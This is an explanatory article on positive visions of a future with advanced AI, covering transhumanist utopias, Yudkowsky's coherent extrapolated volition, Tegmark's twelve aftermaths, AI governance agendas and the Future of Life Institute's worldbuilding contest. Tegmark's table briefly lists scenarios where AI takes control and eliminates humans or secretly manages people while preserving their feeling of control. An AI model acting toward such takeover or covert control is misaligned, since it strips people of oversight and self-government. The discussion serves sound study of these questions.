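# Positive visions of a future with advanced AI: why they are scarce and who has tried to supply them

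## What a positive vision is, and the claim that few exist

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), a positive vision is a description of a future with advanced AI that its author presents as worth aiming for. Some are a paragraph of hopes about medicine and clean energy, while others describe who governs, who owns what and how people spend their days. Novelists, philosophers, economists, AI researchers and company executives have written them. Yet people who worry about the dangers of AI often complain that hardly any exist, and that the industry is building a powerful technology without a worked-out idea of the society it should lead to.

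William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought and a founder of the effective altruism movement, discussed the lack of positive visions in a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that many companies want to build AI as good as humans, but that on the question of what a good society would look like if humans shared it with trillions of AI beings, "there's nothing". He added that he had no clue either, despite being a moral philosopher. In *Viatopia*, an essay Forethought published in January 2026, he made the broader claim that almost no one has described what should come after superintelligence. Without such a description, he argues, markets and rivalry between states will determine the outcome, and there is little reason to expect it to be anywhere near as good as it could be.

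### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every domain. An author who imagines a future with only AGI can leave courts, parliaments and firms roughly as they are, but one who includes superintelligence has to explain what is left for humans to decide.

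Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it in nearly those terms and adds that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. But researchers use the word in several senses. In one that *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies, a system is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users set. Even if alignment in that sense succeeded, a positive vision would still need to address which users the system serves and what they ought to want from it.

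A vision also differs from a forecast and a plan. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, a vision describes what would be good, and a plan sets out the steps that lead there. For example, the claim that machines will do most paid work by some date is a forecast. A society in which everyone has a guaranteed income and chooses how to spend the day is a vision. A plan would have to name the tax that pays for the income, the legislature that passes it and the order in which things happen. Futures researchers make similar distinctions. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study that used scenario writing to explore generative AI in the news, cites a division into predictive scenarios (what will happen), explorative ones (what can happen) and normative ones (how a specific target can be reached). Even normative scenarios take their target as given, and MacAskill's complaint is that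 almost nobody supplies one.

### Why disasters are easier to describe

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers the most general explanation of why positive visions are scarce. Extinction, mass suffering and the permanent loss of human power are bad under nearly all value systems, so a writer who warns of them can assume the reader agrees. Good futures can take many more forms, and choosing among them requires value judgments that people disagree about.

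People who would probably all agree that extinction is bad can still disagree about what a good future looks like. In 2020 the World Economic Forum launched an initiative that gathered more than 150 economists, science-fiction writers and AI experts to imagine good economic futures with AI. Russell and Susskind (2021) report in *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* that the participants disagreed about whether the end of traditional work would be welcome. One camp thought people would use their freedom to explore, volunteer and improve themselves, usually with the support of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The other camp saw a basic income as an admission of failure, because it assumes that most people will have nothing of economic value to contribute.

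Authors also have a historical reason for caution. MacAskill points out that many utopias since Plato's *Republic* look dystopian to modern readers, and he expects our descendants to find ours just as repellent. Positive futures are also hard to make interesting. *How We Created A Virtual Workshop*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, describes a session that the blog's editor helped design for the World Economic Forum project. He had learned from an earlier exercise that explicitly positive futures can feel boring, because stories depend on conflict and a world without much trouble supplies little of it. He also suspects that people fear losses more than they value gains, and so find it easier to picture what a technology will take away. These are a practitioner's impressions, though people who have tried to write a utopia will recognise the first problem.

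None of this explains a change over time, since people disagreed about the good life just as much in 2000 as they do now. Yet Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder, writing on the same forum in 2024, argue that visions of the benefits of AI have shrunk as AI has come closer. They recall that the early safety movement grew out of a mailing list whose members discussed colonising the universe. Since then, they say, people who think extinction is likely have put all their effort into preventing it, people in policy have avoided talk that sounds like science fiction for fear of looking weird, and fast progress in AI has drawn researchers towards concrete machine-learning problems. They add that Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which both began as grand projects to build AGI, have been increasingly influenced by corporate and product concerns.

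Laine and Hinder offer this as an observation, without data, but it fits how people in the field describe their work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical study, examines a common conception of AI safety in which most of the work is asking how to prevent harm. On that conception, a researcher who designs a good society for 2060 is working outside AI safety and has to find another department, funder or journal for the work.

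### How scarce the visions are

Nobody seems to have counted the positive visions of a future with advanced AI. The nearest thing to a count is *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review of 59 papers that used scenarios to think about the effects of new technologies. The papers span a decade, come from one large computing library, and are all in English. The review examines why the researchers built scenarios and how far they involved outside participants, but not how many of the imagined futures were good. The claim that positive visions are scarce therefore rests on the impressions of people who know the field, and one can test it only by looking for counterexamples.

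Many positive visions of a future with advanced AI already exist. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, calls AI fiction a vast trove, and his few examples range from *The Jetsons* to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live alongside far more intelligent machines. According to the 2026 survey, heads of AI companies often cite the Culture novels as a good future. Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, were writing about desirable futures well before the current AI boom. The survey sorts positive visions into five broad clusters and lists many more that fit none of them.

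Visions also exist outside the circles that MacAskill and the survey mostly address. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the futures that three camps imagine. MIRI, an institute that warns of human extinction from AI, puts survival first and any better future after it. Advocates of abundance picture intelligence and energy reinforcing each other until scarcity ends. DAIR, an institute critical of the AI industry, wants futures that communities help to create, in which society remains free to reshape or refuse AI. Only the first camp belongs to AI safety in the sense used above, so a reader who stays within the safety literature will miss some hopeful futures.

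So "nothing" is literally false, but the World Economic Forum project helps show what is missing. Russell and Susskind made much the same complaint four years before MacAskill, writing that there was "hardly any conversation about what might be desirable". Their experts then produced six visions. In one, the world economy is ten times larger and countries share the gains. In another, large companies develop AI for the common good without holding excessive power. In the other four, displaced workers find newly created professions, society chooses to limit automation, machines take over dull and dangerous tasks, or people with a basic income devote themselves to unpaid activities they find meaningful.

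These are real visions, and they come with policies: a global tax regime, updated antitrust law, stronger unions, and taxes on automation. But the published summary doesn't say who would levy the global tax, at what rate, or how governments with opposed interests would come to agree on it. The visions also conflict, since one would restrain automation to keep people in work while another welcomes a world that needs less work. Russell and Susskind concede that none is "unambiguously achievable or desirable". None of the six gives AI systems a standing of their own, so they don't answer MacAskill's narrower complaint, about how humans and AI beings should live together. Banks's novels do portray such a society, but they don't set out a constitution for one.

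Fiction has its own limits as a guide. Avin notes that authors must entertain to earn a living, that they are under pressure, particularly in film, to give AI a body, usually a robot's, and that hardly anyone holds them to account if they mislead. He also borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for the habit of looking only at utopian and dystopian extremes and leaving the large space between them unexplored. Avin does find plenty of more nuanced work, but much of what he lists (expert surveys, opinion polls, studies within a single discipline) concerns what is likely or possible, and so belongs with forecasts.

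The 2026 survey finds that positive visions tend to lack a theory of transition, meaning an account of how the world gets from its present state to the one the vision describes. It adds that leaders of AI companies usually talk about goals such as curing cancer and solving energy, and don't address questions of power and government. Technical writers, by contrast, describe how AI might develop but not how it would change society. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets out four technological pathways from AGI to superintelligence and the obstacles on each, but leaves the effects on economics, politics and education outside its scope as "currently poorly understood".

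The scarcity claim is defensible if it means that few authors have described both concrete institutions for a world with advanced AI and a route to them. This is also a judgment by readers of the literature, but a new publication could prove it wrong.

### Questions to put to a vision

Four questions bring out how much a given vision contains.

- How do people live in it? An answer covers work, income, family and what fills the day.
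- Which institutions does it have, and what are their powers and rules? "Fair distribution" names a value. A fund that owns shares in AI companies and must pay every adult an equal dividend is an institution.
- How does the world get there, starting from the governments and companies that exist now?
- Who decides, both along the way and after arrival, and can anyone overrule them?

A vision that answers all these questions may still not be a good one. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who spent much of his career on alternatives to capitalism, offers three tests in his book *Envisioning Real Utopias*. Readers of a blog post, *Erik Wright on Envisioning Real Utopias* (2007), were already debating them when the book was a draft. According to the summary in *Transforming Capitalism through Real Utopias* (Wright, 2012), an alternative is desirable if it serves one's moral principles, viable if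 people could sustain it once they had created it, despite any unintended consequences or self-destructive dynamics, and achievable if there is a way to get there from here. Wright calls anyone who considers only desirability "just a plain utopian".

The viability test addresses an objection that Wright attributes to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that deliberate social change generally does more unintended harm than unintended good, and that larger changes do more harm. Wright rejects this pessimism but thinks there are too many historical examples to dismiss the argument. He therefore looked for institutions that people had already tried. One was in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where from the early 1990s neighbourhood assemblies debated the city's spending, proposed projects and elected delegates to a citywide council, which combined the proposals into one budget. One can say exactly who held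 which power there, and other cities have since copied the model.

Wright thought viability deserved more attention than achievability, because too many contingencies lie between the present and any distant date (his example was 2040). The 2026 survey disagrees. It argues that if advanced AI may arrive soon, the dangerous period is the transition itself, when AI is improving quickly, the means of coordination are incomplete and it is unsettled who will hold power. A vision that skips this period omits the part people could act on. Both positions have merit. Wright's warning about prediction still holds, probably more strongly, if AI speeds up change, but writers who expect the transition within a few years cannot put off addressing it.

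### Design use and persuasive use

A vision is useful for design when it helps someone choose or build an institution. MacAskill describes the basic method as picturing a future after AGI that one feels good about, then reasoning backwards to the ways the world could miss it. The World Economic Forum workshop, held online in December 2020 for about 90 people, added a crude test of viability. Small groups first worked out the essential institutions of a good future. Partway through, the organisers announced that a major earthquake had struck, with millions of people wounded, missing or possibly dead, and each group went back to see how its institutions would cope. Such a test can expose a weakness that a description of ordinary life would hide.

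A vision can also be used to persuade, by changing people's attitudes or motivation. The same workshop had this purpose too, since its organisers intended the scenarios as material for a film competition. Russell and Bouée (2020), in *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?*, had announced the competition that autumn and presented imagination as a neglected aid in the struggle for a better future. Laine and Hinder likewise want a compelling story of how things turn out well, so that people can work together towards it. The 2026 survey suggests that constant talk of catastrophe can paralyse some people who hear it.

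Neither example shows that a vision had any effect. The workshop's organisers reported enthusiastic feedback, but this is evidence only that the participants enjoyed it. MacAskill does give an example of speculative work becoming influential. He attended seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and thought the ideas were unrealistic, but he now considers them enormously influential. Those ideas were about a danger, however, and it is not yet clear whether ideas about a good outcome can have as much influence.

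The two uses can support each other. Wright observed that people are more likely to mobilise around an alternative they believe will work than around one that seems a fantasy. He wrote that the limits of what a society can do depend partly on what its members think possible, unlike the speed of light, which was a limit before anyone discovered it. If he is right, a tested design for an institution can persuade people in a way that a picture of happy lives cannot.

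## Early descriptions of a good future, and why research turned away from them, 1995 to 2021

Two transhumanist writers, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later became better known for warning about AI, so the early hopes and the later fears came partly from the same people. They wrote in depth about what makes a life good, but much less about who would govern and within what limits.

### Engineering happiness

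In 1995 the British philosopher David Pearce put *The Hedonistic Imperative* online. This manifesto argues that humanity should use genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals. Pearce observes that people's moods tend to return to a personal baseline after events such as a pay rise or a bereavement. If so, social reform can remove many causes of misery without making people much happier for long. Pearce therefore wants to raise the baseline by changing the genes that influence it.

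Pain is useful, though, because someone who can't feel a burn may leave a hand on the stove. Pearce replies that a change in feeling protects the hand, and that this change need not involve pain. People could live on what he calls gradients of bliss, where danger would make them feel just enough less wonderful to act.

AI plays only a small part in this plan. Pearce describes how life would feel and, in broad terms, which technologies would make it possible. In later essays he expects parents to drive much of the change by choosing genes for their children. But parents can't choose genes for wild animals, and redesigning whole ecosystems would require an authority with enormous power. He says little about what that authority should be or who could overrule it.

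Bostrom, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Pearce in 1998, made a related case in "Letter from Utopia" (2008), which is addressed to a present-day human from a possible future self. The letter-writer asks the reader to remember the best moments of their life and treats these as faint hints of what life could be. To get there, the writer says, humanity must secure life against ageing and death, increase its mental powers and deepen its well-being. The letter is meant to make the reader want this future, and it doesn't describe a government, a system of property or a timetable. Bostrom largely left the question of how people would fill such a life to his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*.

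### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2000 Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who wanted superintelligence to be built, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes its mission as building safe advanced AI for the enormous good it could do. Anyone who builds such a system has to give it goals, and a description of a good world can be a dangerous goal. Burden gives the example of a machine that solves world hunger by killing people when they become hungry. Even if a machine carried out its instructions exactly as intended, its makers could end up imposing the values of their own time on later generations.

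In a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky proposed having the machine work out what humanity would want. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

1. Start from what a person is trying to achieve as well as what they ask for. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, while his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B.
2. Extrapolate. The machine predicts what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. It corrects their factual mistakes and gives them more time to think. It also takes account of wishes about wishes (a smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes) and of what people would learn from each other.
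3. Look for agreement. The machine compares the results across humanity. Where the extrapolated wishes converge, it has something to act on, and where they conflict it holds back. Yudkowsky wanted blocking an action to be easier than approving one. He also wanted more agreement for actions that would steer humanity into a narrower range of futures.
4. Act on the result, which may include replacing the whole procedure with another.

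Because of the last step, coherent extrapolated volition is only a starting procedure, which Yudkowsky called an "initial dynamic". The programmers have to write only what the machine runs first. Humanity, once extrapolated, might ask for a few background rules and otherwise to be left alone, or for a quite different way of making decisions. Yudkowsky also hoped that a procedure that counted everyone would give people less reason to fight over who programs the machine. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls this kind of vision a generator, because it specifies a process for producing good outcomes without committing to what they look like.

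The proposal leaves out many details. Burden asks how much agreement would count as coherence, and regards the proposal as a design philosophy more than a blueprint. The 2026 survey adds that a machine might distort people's preferences while extracting them, or find nothing coherent to converge on. A person who meets the same arguments in a different order may reach a different conclusion, so someone has to choose how the extrapolation runs. Yudkowsky's definition is to extrapolate as people would wish, but the choice then has to be made within the calculation.

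Yudkowsky's proposal is the closest of these early ones to a constitution. It has an electorate (everyone, in idealised form) and an executive with nearly unlimited power. But no living person casts a vote, and Yudkowsky set no exact threshold for a decision. He considered one outside check, a "last judge" who could see the predicted outcome and veto it but not amend it. The later idea of a long reflection, in which humanity deliberates before making permanent choices, has a similar purpose but leaves more of the thinking to people.

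Burden reports that Yudkowsky's institute then moved from trying to create advanced AI to working on its dangers, although it isn't clear exactly when, and that it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012.

### Fun Theory

Yudkowsky also wrote about what people would do all day if things went well. His Fun Theory sequence, a series of blog posts finished in January 2009, took up George Orwell's complaint that writers can't imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live. He worried that people who can't picture a future worth having will lose the motivation to work for one. The sequence was therefore meant to persuade, but someone designing an imagined world can also use it to check what people would still need if hunger, disease and drudgery were gone.

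They would need challenge. Video game players don't usually want a button that wins the game for them, and Yudkowsky thinks the right replacement for dull or painful work is more interesting work. They would also need novelty that teaches them something. Yudkowsky discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who alters his own mind to carve table legs with endless enthusiasm. The character stops learning anything important, and Yudkowsky counts this as a loss. The example is a problem for Pearce's view, since a technology that raises everyone's mood could make that life feel excellent too.

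Finally, people's choices would have to matter. If a kind superintelligence stepped in whenever something was about to go wrong, nobody's effort would decide anything. Yudkowsky preferred that it change the background conditions, as if amending the laws of nature, and then let people run their own lives. He disliked Banks's Culture for the same reason, because the machines are in charge and the humans become minor characters. He didn't think real stakes required today's level of suffering, since a plan can fail, and a person can care a great deal that it failed, without anyone being in agony.

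In some of the posts about other people, Yudkowsky suggested smaller communities in which more people could excel, because a person who competes with billions will nearly always find someone better. In his short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", an AI gives everyone an ideal companion made for them, but sends the men to Mars and the women to Venus, away from the partners they already had. The AI has some grasp of what makes people happy, yet the result horrifies the main character, who wanted to keep his wife.

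Fun Theory comes closest to describing institutions when it proposes smaller communities and stable background rules. Yudkowsky doesn't say in any detail who would write the rules or how people would change one that turned out badly. The rules could come from coherent extrapolated volition, which he proposed in an earlier paper, but that would leave the AI to work out what they should be.

### Tegmark's twelve aftermaths

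Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described both hopeful and disastrous futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Its twelve "aftermath" scenarios are possible long-run results of the race to build advanced AI.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live in peace under property rights |
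| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds live in peace without property and with a guaranteed income |
| Gatekeeper | An AI prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes little |
| Protector god | A hidden AI helps people while preserving their feeling of control |
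| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use what it produces, for good or ill |
| Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of humans |
| Descendants | AI replaces humans, who come to see the machines as worthy heirs |
| Zookeeper | AI keeps some humans, who feel like animals in a zoo |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state blocks superintelligence for good |
| Reversion | Society returns to a pre-technological way of life |
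| Self-destruction | Humanity destroys itself by other means before it builds superintelligence |

Several of these scenarios describe institutions in more detail than the earlier texts do. Under the benevolent dictator, for example, the Earth has separate sectors for people who care most about art, religion, pleasure or wild nature. Some rules apply everywhere, each sector adds its own, and people may move between sectors. Tegmark also points out weaknesses. In the libertarian utopia, machines would come to own most of the wealth, and it's unclear why they would go on respecting the property of humans who had little to offer them. The egalitarian utopia has no reliable way to stop someone from building a superintelligence and upsetting everything. But the scenarios begin after the struggle over who controls AI has ended, so they leave out most of how the world would get there.

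The Future of Life Institute ran an online survey alongside the book, asking about choices that separate the scenarios, such as whether people wanted superintelligence at all and whether humans or machines should be in control. Respondents chose to take part, and many had presumably read the book or followed the institute's work, so the results can show that interested readers disagree but not what the public wants. Tegmark found no consensus on which of the twelve futures was desirable, and thought each had something objectionable.

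### Ideal governance as a research field

A year later, Dafoe (2018), a political scientist, tried to turn the design of good institutions into a research field. *AI Governance* set out an agenda for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It divided the field into three clusters and compared them to parts of building a new city. Research on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel. Research on AI politics is like studying what developers, residents and businesses each want and how they might harm one another. Research on ideal governance is like drawing up the master plan by working out which infrastructure, laws and norms would make the best city.

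Dafoe wanted a master plan partly to give people something to steer towards, and partly because rivals may cooperate more readily if they can see an appealing result. He asked who may take which decisions, under what conditions and by what voting rules, and how a system can resist both totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority. Earlier writers had mostly skipped these questions. He listed the tools countries already use, including elections, independent courts, federalism and limits on state power, and urged the field to recruit political scientists instead of trying to "reinvent good governance".

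His best argument for starting early is that it may be possible to get binding promises to share the wealth from advanced AI now, but much harder once the winners know who they are. Nobody yet knows who will own that wealth, people care less about distant gains than near ones, and an extra billion means less to someone who is already very rich, so people give up little by promising now. Thinking about a good future is useful for design here because it identifies something to build and a reason to build it early.

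Yet ideal governance takes up four of the agenda's more than fifty pages, and Dafoe calls it the least developed cluster in the document and among people working on AI governance. "Positive Visions" gets a single paragraph. In it, Dafoe says that a feasible model of long-run governance is unlikely to be simple any time soon, but that a simple, appealing picture of the benefits of cooperation could still help motivate people to cooperate. He suggests a name, "Paretotopia?", in a one-word footnote. So even in this agenda, the positive vision was mainly a means of persuasion, separate from the work on institutions.

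The agenda describes institutions for avoiding an AI arms race in more detail than institutions for achieving a good outcome. In its politics cluster, Dafoe describes four possible international agencies, from weakest to strongest. The first would set safety standards. The second would also verify compliance and authorise states to impose sanctions, and the third could enforce the rules itself. The fourth would control the dangerous technology directly, like the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed for nuclear energy in 1946.

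Dafoe writes that the agenda is mostly about risks because they are often more urgent to anticipate than opportunities, markets are less likely to deal with them, and loss-averse people gain a lot when someone prevents a loss. These are reasonable grounds for one document. But if every researcher applies them, no one will study the opportunities, and Dafoe himself considers some of them urgent, such as early promises to share wealth.

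### Near-term regulation takes over, 2021 to 2023

The Future of Life Institute (2019) published slides by Dafoe that still include "appealing positive visions" under ideal governance. The slides list policy separately, as the work of turning long-term goals into near-term action. Over the next few years, work on policy grew enormously, while work on ideal governance did not.

The field was tiny at first. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview of work motivated by AI's very long-term effects, guessed that around 60 people were doing it. Demand for immediate advice later rose sharply, especially after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed safety standards, reporting duties and means of enforcement for the most capable AI models. The paper lists the Centre for the Governance of AI, where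 Dafoe had written his agenda, as its first affiliation, followed by others including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. That autumn, governments took up the subject at the UK AI Safety Summit and in the G7's Hiroshima Process. The European University Institute's *Frontier AI power and the public interest* notes that the officials behind these initiatives presented frontier AI as a historic turning point.

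Overviews of the field changed too. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, sorts research into problems, options and proposals, with no heading for ideal governance. *A summary of current work in AI governance* discusses the field in terms of preventing existential risks and covers a range of threat models. It also notes that some people prefer to talk about governing "advanced AI systems", partly because the older label, "long-term", makes the decisions sound far away.

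Ideal governance was already the weakest cluster in 2018, before the rush to regulation. New people and attention probably went to regulation and left ideal governance about as small as it had been. The timing also fits the explanation that regulation displaced ideal governance, but there was little to displace. No one seems to have tested either explanation. *Possible directions in AI ideal governance research*, a list of questions for newcomers, includes why there has been so little of this research.

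A few people did defend the approach. *What if AI development goes well*, a forum post from around the time of the Future of Life Institute's 2022 worldbuilding contest, answers three objections. One is that ideal theories are dangerous because they force everyone into a single way of life or excuse present harm for the sake of a future good. The post replies that people can design institutions without prescribing private lives, and can revise an ideal as they work toward it. Another objection is that ideals discourage people by showing how far they have to go. The post replies that different things motivate different people, and that some find hope more engaging than the prospect of extinction.

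The remaining objection is that ideal theories don't help anyone act. The post responds by using the World Economic Forum's six scenarios to illustrate how the choice of vision affects the choice of policy. If society wants machines to take over only dull jobs, it should develop AI that works alongside people, but if it wants them to take over all work, a basic income may make more sense. This shows that ideal governance can be useful. But a funder who can pay for only one researcher also needs to know whether it is more useful than work on next year's regulation, and the post doesn't compare the two.

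One commenter raised a harder practical problem, which is that any detailed account of how to govern a world with advanced AI will seem weird. Modern society would have baffled an educated person of a thousand years ago, and advanced AI may change the world at least as much again. AI governance already struggles to be taken seriously. The post itself concedes that weird theories may be ineffective, so a researcher trying to influence ministers in 2023 had good reason to avoid them.

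### Karnofsky on why utopias repel readers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for good descriptions of the future and was disappointed. He recounts the search in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, one of two posts on the subject from 2021. The only relevant academic field he found, utopian studies, is part of literary criticism, and many of its members seemed more interested in dystopia. When he asked people at its annual conference why they had come, a common answer was "It was close by." He contrasted this with the large social-science literature on auctions, and thought there should be at least a few dozen papers on where society hopes to go.

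Some people think utopia is neglected because of its history, since belief in a perfect end state can be used to justify terrible means. Karnofsky wasn't persuaded, because people sometimes use strong views about present-day policy to justify bad means too. He thought the problem was the descriptions of utopia themselves, which share three faults.

These descriptions are dull because they leave out conflict and challenge, which give life much of its meaning and hold many friendships together. They are homogeneous because a writer has to pick particular activities to make daily life vivid. Any one way of life appeals to only a small part of the population, so when everyone in the book lives that way, it looks as if somebody is forcing them. They are also alien, because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily list, so an invented world always seems to be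 missing something.

Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community. Its members work four hours a day, choose their jobs, and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and study. Each of these sounds like an improvement, but together they made Karnofsky imagine fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. He suspects that *Brave New World* was easier to write than people think, because a detailed utopia already worries readers in the ways a dystopia is meant to.

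A writer can avoid this by describing freedom in the abstract. Robert Nozick did so in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which proposes a framework where people form voluntary communities and can leave any of them. But abstractions are hard to picture, so they don't move readers. Karnofsky thinks a utopia repels people more as it gets more specific and interests them less as it gets more general. He also cites Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" as an example of the abstract approach.

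A few years earlier, Karnofsky had collected utopias from existing writing, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate them through Positly, an online service that recruits study participants. None averaged 4 or higher on a 5-point scale. The highest-rated one resembled Nozick's, a world where people may do whatever they like so long as they don't interfere with others. This surprised Karnofsky because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he had written around government did very badly.

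Individual features scored much higher than whole worlds. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports scores of 4.5 or higher for "no one goes hungry", the absence of violent conflict, and the absence of discrimination by race or gender. All three are absences of something bad, which fits the idea that people agree more easily about what is terrible than about what is good.

The survey is weak evidence for the rest of Karnofsky's argument. A low score doesn't show whether a reader found a world dull, homogeneous or alien, or disliked how he had written it. A full description also contains more claims than a single feature, so readers have more to object to. In the winning text, everyone can afford whatever they want and feels happy, wealthy and fulfilled, so its score may partly reflect the wealth. A version without the line about happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third, which suggests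 that freedom had some appeal of its own, although that version also implied abundance. The respondents were a few hundred people recruited online, most of them on the left, so they aren't representative of humanity.

Karnofsky responded by laying out a spectrum of possible worlds and inviting readers to find their own place on it, rather than looking for one description that satisfies everybody. The conservative end is today's world without cancer, and readers can remove other things they would be glad to lose. At the radical end, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, a world he expects most people to dislike. In one of the worlds in between, people don't need to work for food or medical care. They spend their time on far more ambitious art, games and science, and they still compete, get jealous and sometimes fail. Another is much the same, except that most people have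 become calmer and suffer less when they fail.

He then combined them. In his "meta" option, each person starts in a waiting room with four doors, one for each of these worlds, and chooses a door and a rule for reconsidering. For example, they might always remember that they can leave by silently reciting a pass code, or they might forget the waiting room and return to it after ten years. Anyone can design a new world and add a door. Karnofsky found this option somewhat plausible and satisfying, though he wouldn't say the same of any of the four worlds. He doesn't report testing it on anyone else. In *Utopia links*, he wrote that when he asked his readers for fictional utopias, he predicted that one of their suggestions would strike some people as a utopia and others as a dystopia.

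The waiting room deals with homogeneity fairly well, but it depends on an institution that Karnofsky doesn't describe. That institution has to keep the doors open, return people who have forgotten they can leave, and stop one world from seizing another's resources. It has power over every world, and no citizen can leave its jurisdiction. Nozick's framework has the same gap unless one trusts the state that protects everyone's right to exit.

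Karnofsky didn't intend any of this as a blueprint. He expects people to improve the world through many separate decisions, some of which they will reverse, and thinks the result could be far better than anyone can now imagine. On that view, it is more useful to design a way of making and correcting decisions than a blueprint. He discussed one such method, sortition (choosing decision-makers by lot), in a later post on ideal governance.

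## The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest, 2022

In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, offered prize money for descriptions of a good future with AGI. Entrants also had to explain, year by year, how the world got there, an explanation missing from most earlier visions.

### Why an organisation known for warnings paid for hope

The institute is best known for warning that new technologies could cause human extinction. In its launch post, the Future of Life Institute wrote that preventing catastrophe is only half of its mission, and that the other half is to promote uses of technology that benefit all life on Earth. It gave four goals for the contest:

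1. Encourage people to think about the future in more positive terms.
2. Find inspiration for its own policy work, and for projects it could run or fund.
3. Meet possible collaborators from outside its network, especially artists and writers, whom it had few of.
4. Improve its messaging.

The second goal concerns design. If an entrant had a good account of how the world avoided an AI arms race, the institute could investigate the idea and perhaps campaign for it, though someone would still have to turn the story into policy. The first and fourth goals concern persuasion.

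The fourth came from a problem the institute had met in its own work. A vivid picture of disaster can lead people to oppose a technology altogether because a bad outcome is possible, however unlikely. Communicators often pair the warning with a solution, but the institute thought this wasn't enough, because learning that a risk can be reduced doesn't give people a reason to accept any risk. They also need to know what they might gain, and the institute admitted that it found the gains from AGI hard to describe.

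### Worldbuilding as a method

Worldbuilding means constructing a detailed, coherent fictional world, here to explore possible futures. Novelists and film studios do it to give their stories a setting with consistent rules. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, used *Star Wars* as his example in the institute's podcast interview *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). In that world, faster-than-light travel is easy, AI has advanced only as far as robots of about human ability, and a viewer would be surprised to see something from *Star Trek*.

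Aguirre thinks the method works because it makes people be specific. Someone thinking about the future in the abstract may write only that it will have self-driving cars, but describing a person getting into one means deciding who owns the car, what happens if the passenger has been drinking, and whether the car reports on them. Each decision implies a law or a business model. He also thinks people who start from the present tend to imagine small changes to it, and that jumping ahead to 2045 frees them from this habit.

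Aguirre's evidence is a meeting the institute held in 2019, the Augmented Intelligence Summit, where about 40 or 50 people built a future world under similar rules and played roles in it. They came up with AI assistants that have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in their user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer must. Aguirre says the idea led to two published papers, and he doubts that he and his colleagues would have thought of it otherwise. This is the organisers' own account, and the same people might have reached the idea in an ordinary discussion about lawyers. Still, the exercise produced a proposal that a legislature could write into law.

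### The rules, the entries and the judging

Entrants had to describe a world that was plausible and that people would want to live in, though it didn't have to be the most likely one. It also had to fit these ground rules:

- The year is 2045, and AGI arrived at least five years ago.
- Technology is improving fast, and AI is changing one sector after another.
- The US, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are quickly gaining influence.
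- The world still has problems, but it has avoided major wars and other global disasters.
- Life in 2045 isn't dystopian, and people have good reason to be hopeful.

Anna Yelizarova, who organised the contest with Aguirre, said they chose 2045 because most people alive today could imagine living to see it. Aguirre added that they kept world politics close to its present state so that entrants could focus on what AI changes.

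Each entry had four parts. The first was a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one statistic for every year, such as a new treaty and a change in GDP. Gaps counted against an entry, and the institute disqualified any timeline that covered fewer than ten years. The second part was two short stories, each about a day in someone's life in 2045. For the third, entrants answered 14 set questions, mostly in under 250 words each. The fourth was an original piece of art, music, video or other non-text media.

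The questions covered much of what a vision needs to explain, and they made it hard to write only about clean energy and cured diseases. Entrants had to say how their world kept AGI safe, whether one system was far more powerful than the rest, and how countries avoided an arms race. They had to say where national decisions were made in the US, the EU and China, and whether wealth had become more or less equal. They also had to invent a new social institution, give the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, and name human rights that had improved and others that had become less secure.

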